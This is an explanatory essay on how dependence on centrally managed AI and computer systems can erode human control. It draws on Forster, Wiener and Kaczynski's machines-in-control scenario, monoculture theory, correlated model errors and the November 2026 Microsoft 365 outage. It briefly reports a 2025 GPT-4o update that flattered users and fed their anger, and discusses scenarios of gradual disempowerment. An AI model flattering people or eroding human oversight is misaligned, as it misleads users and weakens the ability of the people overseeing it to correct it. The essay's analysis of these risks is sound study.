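# Dependence on centrally managed AI and computer systems, and how human control over them can be lost

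## What central management and dependence mean, and where the worry comes from

A centrally managed system is a machine system that many people and institutions use but that one operator, a company or a public body, runs, updates and can withdraw. Large AI chatbots, cloud computing services and much self-updating office software work this way. The concern is that users may come to need such systems so badly that nobody can correct or stop them when they go wrong. This concern is older than the electronic computer. A 1909 short story contains most of it, and mathematicians, programmers and critics of technology have restated it since.

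Writers on AI safety now treat dependence on AI as one kind of risk among several. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey meant as a textbook chapter, distinguishes systemic risk from misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not want. Systemic risk comes from the way AI fits into institutions and can arise even if no single system misbehaves. It includes overdependence and the "enfeeblement" of people who hand over mental work they used to do themselves. A related term, gradual disempowerment, means a step-by-step loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in its institutions.

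### One operator, many users

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in 2022, runs on machines that OpenAI controls. A user's phone or browser only sends text to those machines and shows the answer. OpenAI can replace the model overnight, or edit the standing instructions that go with every conversation, and every user gets the changed system without installing anything. Users can't keep running the old version. By contrast, a word processor bought on disc in 1995 would work as before even if its maker went out of business.

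People depend on such a system when they cannot do an important task acceptably without it. Many people use one without depending on it. The difference is largely whether they have a fallback, meaning another way of doing the task, by people or by a different system, that is ready when the first fails. Suppose a hospital drafts its discharge letters with a chatbot. If its doctors could write the letters themselves tomorrow by working a longer day, the hospital uses the chatbot without depending on it. If it has since filled the saved hours with extra patients and hired doctors who never learned to write the letters, it depends on the chatbot, although the software and the number of letters are the same. The exit cost is the money, time and lost performance that stopping or replacing the system would involve.

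A similar distinction applies to control. Formal control is the legal right and technical means to change or stop a system. Effective control is the ability to do so in practice, with consequences the controller will accept. A ministry that can lawfully shut down its benefits software but has no other way to pay pensions has formal control and very little effective control. Users of a chatbot have no formal control over it, but they can stop using it until they become dependent on it. The operator has formal control, but may be unable to use it without wrecking its customers' business or its own.

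Delegating decisions to machines is not in itself a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A manager who understands the reasons for a program's advice, and is still able and willing to override it, has given up little control.

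### The argument in five steps

The worry that all this could end badly is an argument with several parts, and people who accept or reject it often have only one of the parts in mind. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A useful system spreads, because it does some job better or more cheaply than whatever did the job before.
2. Its users lose their fallback. Skills fade, staff leave, older equipment goes to scrap.
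3. Checking weakens, because a system that is usually right gives people little reason to look.
4. The system goes wrong and nobody catches it. Either someone corrupts it, with a hidden or unauthorized change that makes it serve ends its users did not agree to, or its work outgrows the people who are supposed to monitor it.
5. Stopping it costs too much, so the people with formal control leave it running.

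Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about a similar chain of their own, in which people transfer authority to AI, then lose meaningful agency, then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Even if each of the five steps had a four-in-five chance of following from those before it, the whole chain would have only about a one-in-three chance. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they surely differ from step to step.

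The steps also affect one another, which is easy to miss when multiplying figures that were guessed separately. People who can no longer do a task are poor judges of whether a machine has done it well, so losing the fallback makes weak checking more likely. But a system can also go wrong unnoticed before anyone depends on it. In its first week, a fast enough system could already be acting faster than its monitors can follow, though stopping it then would disrupt far less.

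### Forster's Machine

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined humanity living underground in identical single rooms. A worldwide Machine supplies air, food, beds, music and conversation at the press of a button, and a Central Committee publishes the Machine's manual. The heroine, Vashti, gives and attends lectures from her armchair and dislikes going out.

In Forster's story, people lose their fallback early and with little protest. The authorities abolish respirators, the breathing masks that let people visit the surface. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject matter, then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from other lectures. By this time each technician knows one portion of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. Forster writes that people tend it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

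Then the Machine starts to fail. The music develops gasping noises, the bath water stinks, and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, but nothing is fixed, and they get used to each defect. One day the beds fail to appear everywhere in the world at once, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The emergency measures include asking the people of Sumatra to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France. When the Machine stops, the silence alone kills many thousands of people, who have never lived without its hum.

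In Forster's story, a useful system spreads, the fallback disappears, and checking gradually gives way to acceptance. The people monitoring the Machine no longer understand it, though this is because their abilities have declined while the Machine has hardly grown. Forster deals less directly with the difficulty of stopping it. Nobody ever tries to switch the Machine off, so people face the consequences of losing it only when it breaks. There is one small hint of the problem when the air-ships go on flying empty because it is easier to keep them up than to stop them. The story is fiction, and Forster was free to decide that almost nobody kept a spare mask, but it does show that the argument doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent or malicious.

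### Wiener on control that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was concerned about the speed at which machines act. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may be unable to intervene in a machine they have made. He granted that we can probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but the machine may finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing. Criticism then comes too late to matter, and "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

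His example was a checkers program that scored positions by weighing factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games, worked out which weights best matched the games it had won, and resumed with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors and could read every line of the code, but could not have predicted how the program would play.

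Wiener compared such a designer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are. The patient falls over as surely as someone with paralysis. Similarly, a working off switch does not help people who cannot tell when to press it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

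This describes how a system outgrows its monitors more exactly than Forster does anywhere. But the factory owner could stop the line at any time and would save money by doing so. His problem is that he lacks the information to know he should. The ministry has no other way to pay pensions, so stopping its system would leave them unpaid. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Wiener does touch on the gap between formal and effective control in an aside on slavery, where he supposes that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

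### Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations, and was startled by how people took to it. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (Weizenbaum, 1976), describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a private universe. The trouble begins when a program grows large without a plan. When a part fails unexpectedly, the programmer patches it until the visible fault goes away. Nobody has a theory of the whole system, so nobody knows what else the patch has disturbed, and the system becomes less stable as it grows. Unlike the learning machines that concerned Wiener, such a program is hard to understand only because it is disorganized.

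In a passage from the book that the online magazine Edge reproduces, Weizenbaum also argued that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed there that removing it would fatally damage the whole. He called this close to a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment. His argument covers both the lost fallback and the prohibitive difficulty of leaving. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT report written under Weizenbaum's supervision, Rosenberg (1980) argued that the incomprehensibility of a system and the necessity to trust it are closely related. On that account, people stop checking because they cannot check, rather than because the system has usually been right.

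The technology writer Kevin Kelly replied to Weizenbaum on his blog, The Technium, by replacing the word "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage. He thought that everything in it might hold equally for the press. Modern society could not remove printing without disaster either, and hardly anyone wants the option back. Being indispensable does not seem to be a harm in itself. But there were always many presses and printers, and no single firm could alter every book in the world overnight. The comparison leaves out central management, which has to provide most of the argument's force.

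### Joy, Kaczynski and drift

The best-known short statement of the argument was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy (2000) quoted the long passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. Kaczynski's bombs had also gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but he wrote that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

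In the passage's scenario, computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. People let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make. The machines are then in effective control, even though humanity never handed over power on purpose and the machines never seized it. By that point, "turning them off would amount to suicide".

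The passage describes a useful system that spreads until people have lost their fallback, can no longer monitor it and would face ruin if they stopped it. Weak checking hardly figures, since the passage assumes that the machines' decisions really are better, and relying on a better decision is not a mistake. Kaczynski wrote that humanity "might easily" slide into such a position but gave no reason why people who saw it coming would fail to keep a fallback. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, who had designed supercomputers, said of Kurzweil's vision, in which people merge with robots, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He evidently meant this as reassurance, but it may not be reassuring, since Forster's characters got used to foul bath water as their Machine failed.

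The passage's second scenario fits central management somewhat better. In it, people keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems, and ordinary people control only small private machines such as a car or a home computer. Only the operator of a large system then has effective control over it.

Joy himself feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves, because individuals or small groups might build them from knowledge alone. That is nearly the opposite of a danger from a few central operators. The Register had already complained that spring, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), that people had seized on the Kaczynski extract and overlooked the argument around it.

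Corruption plays no part in Forster's story, Wiener's article or Kaczynski's passage. When the beds fail in Forster's story, the crowd shouts, wrongly, that someone is meddling with the Machine.

### How widely people use AI, and what that proves

Hundreds of millions of people now use ChatGPT, and only a few companies develop the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, graded seven developers in a safety index that Grey and Segerie reproduce, which gives a rough idea of the number. Specialists worry about this concentration. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the centralization of power among the five most severe. Even assuming practical countermeasures,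 they gave it more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers stress that these figures are averages of opinion. They mention overreliance on AI as an emerging risk, but it was not in the top five.

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of dependence, because someone who asks for a recipe and someone who can no longer do their job without AI each count as one weekly user. The share of firms that use AI has the same defect, since a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that settles insurance claims with one. Having several suppliers may also let a customer leave any one of them easily, though leaving all of them at once would be harder.

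A small system can also have very dependent users. *The Computer Utility and the Community*, a 1967 paper by Robert Fano of MIT, described a central computer that many people there shared from their own terminals. MIT first demonstrated the system in November 1961, and Fano wrote that within a few years it was an indispensable research tool for many of its users. Its whole user base was negligible by today's standards. Fano liked the system, however, and nobody seems to have tested his claim by taking it away.

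The best test of how much people depend on a system is what happens when they lose it. An outage, a withdrawn product or a deliberate removal, such as the removal of Anthropic's model Claude from the Pentagon, shows how long the work stops, how much worse people do it in the meantime and what it takes for them to find another way. User counts don't measure any of these effects.

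## What central management gains, and how it spreads a single fault

On an ordinary day, most organizations that hand their email or document drafting to a central operator probably do better than they would alone, because the operator usually does the work more cheaply, secures it better and fixes problems sooner. But a mistake by the operator can affect all its customers at once. The savings and the shared risk both come from running one system instead of a thousand, so a customer can't easily get the savings without the risk.

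### What one operator can do for everyone

The cost of running a frontier model grows with use, but the costs of training, safety testing and much of the engineering stay roughly the same whether a thousand people use it or 500 million. If those fixed costs came to $500 million, for example, they would be $1 per user with 500 million users and $500,000 per user with a thousand. The shared computer at MIT that Robert Fano described in 1967 made sense for much the same reason.

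Security gets cheaper in the same way. A dental practice with twelve staff won't pay anyone to watch its mail server at three in the morning. A large operator can keep people on duty at that hour and hire specialists to break into its systems before outsiders do. Its staff can use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others. But an intruder who gets past them may reach every customer at once.

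When a central operator repairs a flaw, it repairs it for all its users, whereas a flaw in software that each organization runs itself remains until the last administrator installs the update. Central repairs can still take days. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes a November 2026 memo in which Jason Henderson, president of Microsoft's M365 Core division, said that one urgent fix took five to six days to reach everyone. Henderson wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. Operators often try a change on a few machines and watch for problems before extending it, so some of the extra speed may have to come from watching for less time.

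A central operator can also spot misuse that no single customer could see. Suppose a fraudster uses a thousand chatbot accounts to write ten thousand letters to pensioners. Each account asks for ten polite letters, which looks innocent. Only someone who can see all the accounts will notice that every letter gives the same bank details. The operator of a hosted chatbot can see this, but nobody can if the fraudster runs a downloaded model at home. This kind of detection requires the operator to be able to inspect what its customers type, which many of them don't want.

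Finally, the operator can take a bad product back. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI sent ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model at the time. The new version flattered people, praised poor ideas and encouraged users in their doubts and anger, and many of them complained. On 27 April OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to tone it down. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later explained that it had also trained the new version on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Users didn't have to do anything to get the older model back. If OpenAI had published the flattering version for download instead, some people would probably still be running it.

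This recall went smoothly for reasons that won't always hold. Users could see the fault in their own conversations. The update was only days old, so OpenAI had little doubt about what to undo, and it still had the previous version ready. Users lost very little by going back. But central control had also delivered the flattery to everybody within two days.

### A lower average and a worse worst day

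To see how sharing a system changes the pattern of failures, first suppose that a thousand organizations each run their own, and that each system is down on 2% of days, independently of the others. On any given day, about 20 organizations are without their system. The number stays between 10 and 30 on nearly all days, and the chance that all thousand are down on the same day is practically zero.

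Now suppose they all move to one better-run shared system that is down on only 0.5% of days. The average number of organizations down on a given day falls from 20 to 5. On most days none are down, but on about two days a year (0.5% of 365 is 1.8) all thousand are down at once.

Each organization now has about two bad days a year instead of about seven. If a bad day does the same harm no matter who else is having one, the shared system is better. This is roughly true for a thousand bakeries when the fault stops them printing invoices. Together they lose 7,300 bakery-days a year with separate systems and 1,825 with the shared one.

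The shared system cuts the number of bad days to a quarter, so it stops being worthwhile when a day with everyone down does each organization more than four times as much harm as a day when it is down alone. Hospitals could well reach that point. If one hospital's records fail, it can send ambulances to a nearby hospital whose records still work. With a shared system, the neighbours lose their records too, so that fallback is gone. One long outage can also do more harm than five short ones that add up to the same time, because a ward might manage on paper for four hours but be in real difficulty after twenty.

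An organization choosing a supplier will mostly compare its own seven days with its own two days. It has little reason to count what its neighbours lose when it can no longer stand in for them. So all thousand organizations could make sensible choices for themselves and together produce an arrangement that none would have picked for the whole region.

The half a percent in the example is close to what a large operator achieves. Microsoft reported 99.526% uptime for Microsoft 365, its package of office services, in the first quarter of 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* (2026) calls this the lowest since its records began in 2013. The remaining 0.474% is about ten hours over the three months. However, it is a share of time rather than of days, and much of it may have come from faults that affected only some customers.

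### Why a spare system may fail too

Keeping a second system offers protection, but how much depends on whether the two systems fail for separate reasons. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared fault makes several systems fail at once, and they estimate its effect with a simple formula called the beta-factor model.

Suppose there are n systems, any one of which could do the job alone, and each fails with probability p on a given occasion. Suppose also that a share β of those failures has a common cause that brings down all n together, while the rest strike each system independently. Then, approximately:

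P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The term βp is the chance of the shared fault. The term (1 − β)p is the chance that one system fails independently, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n systems do so at the same time.

If two systems each fail one time in a hundred and their failures share no causes, both will fail together one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If one failure in ten instead has a cause common to both systems (β = 0.1), the shared fault contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and coincidence contributes 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure, although each system still fails one time in a hundred.

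Adding more systems doesn't solve this problem. With β at zero, a third system would cut the risk from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With β at 0.1, it would cut the risk only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and even ten systems would leave it there, because βp doesn't depend on the number of systems. Even if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, two systems fail together about twice as often as they would if they were independent.

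The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every system or none, when in practice it might disable three of five. β is also hard to determine in advance, since customers rarely know what their suppliers have in common. Two chatbots with different names may run in the same data centre, use the same third-party software, or even be the same model under two brands.

### When everyone uses the better ranking

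A shared system can also do harm while it works exactly as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for a simple hiring market with no unexpected shocks. Monoculture, a word borrowed from farming, means the use of the same or very similar systems by many separate parties. The usual worry about it is that one shock, like a new crop disease, will hit everyone.

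In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates, or it can use a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters. The vendor gives the same ranking to anyone who asks. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

A small made-up case shows what can go wrong. Say there are three candidates, of whom one is excellent and the other two are useless. Recruiters put the excellent one at the top 60% of the time, in the middle 20% and at the bottom 20%. The algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. Each firm's chance of getting the excellent candidate then works out as follows:

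| Who uses what | Chance for a firm with recruiters | Chance for a firm with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 44% | – |
| One uses each | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 42.5% |

If both firms start with recruiters, either one can raise its chance of hiring the excellent candidate from 44% to 50.5% by switching to the algorithm. Its rival's chance then falls to 40.5%, but the rival can raise it to 42.5% by switching too. Both firms now have the better tool but are worse off than at the start, and neither can gain by going back alone. The chance that one of them hires the excellent candidate has fallen from 88% to 85%.

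This happens because, with two separate rankings, the firms have two chances to notice the excellent candidate. If the first firm's recruiters overlook her, the other firm's may still rank her first. But if both firms use the same list and she is at the bottom of it, neither hires her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, for recruiters of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm that hires second does better when its rival chose from a less accurate ranking.

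The theorem shows only that such an algorithm exists, but a sufficiently accurate algorithm won't have this effect. If the algorithm in the example ranked the excellent candidate first 80% of the time, and second and third 10% of the time each, the firms would hire her 90% of the time and would be right to share it. The result also depends on the firms wanting the same scarce thing. Two doctors who consult the same diagnostic program don't use up each other's diagnoses, so this form of the trap wouldn't apply to them, although they would still share the program's mistakes.

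The loss in the example is only three points out of 88, and newer theory suggests that such losses tend to be bearable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a hiring market can lose overall when firms act selfishly on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves open the question of other models of monoculture. A limit on the total loss also shows little about who bears it, and the excellent candidate may care a good deal that every firm has the same list.

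### Different models with the same mistakes

If different companies' AI models made different mistakes, customers could avoid monoculture just by choosing different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models' mistakes differ. They took the answers of 71 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public ranking run by Stanford. They did the same for 349 models and 12,032 questions on a ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

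When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offered ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same underlying design. Even after allowing for company and design, more accurate pairs of models made the same mistake more often.

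A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both missed about 22% of all the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models that would explain the overlap. A customer who bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have learned this from the sales material.

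Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree on them more often than chance. Errors in the answer key could also raise agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. So part of the measured agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had missed, so the 60% indicates how often comparing two wrong models would fail to reveal a problem. If the models pick different wrong answers, anyone who compares them can see that something is amiss, but nobody gets that warning when they agree. The 60% isn't a value for β, which concerns how often one cause makes both models fail in the first place.

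This affects the now common practice of using one AI model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade the other models' answers, it gave models less accurate than itself higher scores than they deserved, because it marked as correct any wrong answer it would also have given. The scores were especially inflated for models from its own company.

They also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm ranked the applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from the 20 in the test, about 20% of applicants got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%, since they would all interview the same people. Using a variety of models therefore left out far fewer applicants than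 using one, but far more than random ranking would. Exclusion doesn't by itself prove that the models erred, because 20 perfect judges would also reject the same three quarters. Kim and colleagues also note Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, since those who get offers get more of them and can choose.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But if the mistakes of more accurate models do overlap more, the overlap is probably greater among the more accurate models released since.

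### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

In November 2026, a single fault spread through Exchange Online, the centrally managed mail service behind Microsoft's Outlook, and most users lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Exchange Online is ordinary software, and AI didn't cause the failure. Microsoft's statement of 13 November, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026), described "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", and its longer report a week later also ruled out AI tools. Some features of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, failed during the outage.

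In July, Microsoft started to install a fix on its gateway servers, the machines that receive users' connections and pass them on to services such as email. The fix had a defect that, under certain loads, made too many tasks queue for the same internal resource, a problem called lock contention, until the server stopped responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a post by Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, explaining why nobody caught the defect. The company's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores. Microsoft released the change in stages over several weeks and then ran it worldwide for over three months without trouble.

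At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused connections to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to time out. An automatic system moved the Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Microsoft keeps two gateway systems of different design so that a service can switch if one has trouble, and Lamanna called the move a normal part of the company's resilience efforts. The move added load to the gateway with the hidden defect and changed its traffic pattern, but caused no problems for about 15 hours.

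Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was also missing. Lamanna at first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before. According to IBTimes UK's summary of Microsoft's 20 November report, the servers were offline for routine operations while the company installed the latest version of the service. Both times, Microsoft said the missing capacity would have caused no harm by itself. If traffic stays the same, losing 14% of the servers increases the load on each remaining server by about 16%.

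North American traffic reached its daily peak, and at 16:20 UTC the main failure began. As servers stopped answering, Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to servers that were still working, as it should when a few machines break. But those servers had the same defect, and the extra load triggered it. If half the servers fail, the rest carry twice their usual load, and if 80% fail, five times. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, and the traffic spilled over into other regions. Barriers between groups of servers should have stopped the spread, but they failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

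Microsoft had thousands of spare servers, but they all had the same fault. Rerouting made the outage worse because each server's failure helped cause the next. If the faults had been independent, the same rerouting would have kept nearly everyone online.

Recovery was slow partly because the problem was hard to identify. According to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft did not determine until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the main failure began, that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic. Meanwhile, engineers were exchanging more than 11,000 messages across 11 separate Teams chats. When they brought servers back, waiting users overloaded them and the servers failed again.

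Microsoft usually responds by undoing the latest change, but this fault came from a change made in July, which the tools for undoing recent changes couldn't quickly reverse. Engineers had to write a new update that put the old code back. Then they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. They did this in large batches, sometimes more than half a region at a time. The reversal was in place on part of the system at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, and the main disruption was over by 16:10, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on 14 November.

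Earlier failures ended sooner because a recent change had caused them. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration brought down many of the machines behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and overloaded the rest. The Federal's *Microsoft Azure cloud services restored after major outage; here's what happened* reports that engineers reinstalled the last working configuration and that the disruption lasted a little over eight hours. During another Microsoft 365 fault in July 2026, rerouting gave some relief, and reversing a recent network change then ended the fault for most users, according to the University of Toronto's notice *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026). OpenAI's recall of GPT-4o was easier for the same reason. An operator can fix a fault quickly if it knows which change to reverse, but it is less likely to know this the longer the fault stays hidden.

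Microsoft released this change gradually, and three months of normal use didn't reveal the fault. More varied tests would have been more likely to catch it than another few weeks of waiting. Since the outage, Microsoft has said it will divide its gateways into smaller zones that fail separately, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). That would keep the single operator but reduce the number of customers that one fault can reach.

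The outage disrupted hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service. Hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records. Courts in Singapore and the Philippines also had trouble. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the losses at about $7 billion, which can only be a rough guess. Microsoft eventually delivered all the delayed business email. Teams chats and meetings mostly kept working because Teams, unlike Exchange Online, could run without the faulty gateway. British police forces that had lost their email told people with urgent concerns to use the telephone, which everyone already had.

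Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, both reported errors in the tools that let their chatbots read a user's Microsoft mail, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A firm that paid for both chatbots to have a backup may have found that neither could reliably open its inbox that day. Using several suppliers helps only to the extent that they don't depend on the same system.

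### A shared flaw without a single operator

Five days later, the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which stores and shares classified information, also went down. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed this to urgent patching of PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. AI had helped people find two critical flaws in PHP, and on 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had told organizations to patch at once or take vulnerable systems offline. Clayton said some systems did not come back up after patching. The NSA mentioned only a problem during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, and several people interviewed for CBS News's *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also linked the outage to the PHP patches.

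Banks, airlines and Apple also had failures that week, and the US government said there was no sign that any of them were connected, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*. Shared software can still expose many organizations at once without a central operator. PHP's users run their own copies, yet the flaws left vulnerable systems everywhere open to attack at the same time. Nobody could repair them all from one place, so each organization had to patch its own systems and risk breaking something. Central management has a real advantage in making such repairs, but when systems are separate, a bad patch in one organization needn't stop the others.

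The NSA soon had its network running again, but it kept staggering staff arrival times because it feared the system couldn't cope with everyone logging on at once.

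## How dependence forms and what leaving costs

A customer that wants to leave a system for good has to find another way of doing the work, and how hard that is depends largely on what the customer has done since it first tried the system. Organizations usually become dependent without deciding to, through a series of smaller decisions that are mostly sensible but each make leaving harder.

### From a trial to a commitment

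The hospital that drafts its discharge letters with a chatbot starts with a trial in which ten doctors use it for a month while everyone else writes letters as before. If the doctors dislike it, the hospital cancels the subscription and loses almost nothing.

Then the whole hospital starts using the chatbot every day. Suppose the hospital sends 120 letters a day and the chatbot cuts the time for each from fifteen minutes to five, which saves the doctors 20 hours a day in total. If the hospital stopped using it, the doctors would have to spend those 20 hours again, but they still know how to write letters and could manage with overtime for a while.

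Next, the hospital redesigns its work. Managers fill the 20 hours with 40 half-hour appointments. The pharmacy begins to extract each patient's medicines automatically from the letters, relying on the chatbot's layout. Without the chatbot, the hospital would have to cancel 40 appointments a day or send its letters late. The pharmacy, which never chose the chatbot, would also have to change its work.

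After a few years, three medical secretaries have retired and the hospital hasn't replaced them. Some of the newer doctors have never written a discharge letter unaided. Overtime would no longer be enough to replace the system, because some of the staff can't do the job well. The hospital would first have to hire and train people.

All of this makes it harder to go back to people, but the hospital could still switch to a rival chatbot unless it has also tied itself to its supplier. It may have signed a three-year contract to get a discount. Its safety committee may have approved only one model for use with patients, and would have to test any other from the beginning. Its data may be in a format that only its current supplier's system can use.

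An engineer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches describes how stored data can tie a company to one AI model. The engineer's company builds search tools with an OpenAI model that turns each document into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that a search can find texts with similar meanings by comparing their lists. A different model would produce different lists, and comparing lists from the two models would give plausible but meaningless results. In April 2026 OpenAI told customers that it would switch the model off in October, then said the same day that this was a mistake. By then the engineer had started to work out the cost of replacing the model. Setting up the system had taken an afternoon, but converting every stored document again would have taken weeks and tens of thousands of dollars across dozens of clients. An ordinary chat model is much easier to replace because the customer has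 no converted documents to rebuild.

It helps to separate the parts of the exit cost:

exit cost = S + d × T

S is the one-off cost of the replacement, including new software, training and approvals. T is the number of days the customer has neither the old system nor an acceptable substitute, and d is the amount it loses on each of those days. If the replacement is permanently worse, that is a further loss. Suppose the hospital would spend £50,000 on a replacement, lose £4,000 a day in cancelled appointments, and need 90 working days to get the replacement running. Leaving suddenly would cost it £50,000 + £4,000 × 90, or £410,000. If it could keep the old chatbot until the new one was ready, T would be zero and the cost would be £50,000.

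Daily use and redesigned work raise d. Lost staff and slow approvals lengthen T, and ties to one supplier raise S and often T. Customers can't always choose whether their departure is planned or sudden. Tech Trenches makes this point about the 19 days in 2026 when Anthropic's customers had to do without Claude Fable 5.

### Why reluctant organizations follow

An organization that foresees all this may still find it hard to avoid depending on AI. Suppose two translation agencies each spend £90 on a document and charge £100. One adopts an AI system that reduces its cost to £60, and it cuts its price to £80. The other would lose £10 a document at that price, so it adopts the system too. They compete until both charge £70, which leaves each with the same £10 profit per document that it made at the start.

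Customers benefit because they now pay £30 less. The agencies have gained nothing, but neither can go back to human translation by itself, because it costs £90 and customers will pay only £70. In the hiring example in the previous section, firms that shared a better ranking ended up hiring worse. Here the agencies become dependent on the system even if it is an improvement in every respect.

Competition also makes it expensive to keep a fallback. Suppose a translation agency makes £10 per document, and a cautious rival makes only £5 because it spends the other £5 keeping enough translators in practice. The cautious agency will do very well when the system fails, because it may be the only one still working. But if the system fails only once in ten years, the cautious agency may close before that happens.

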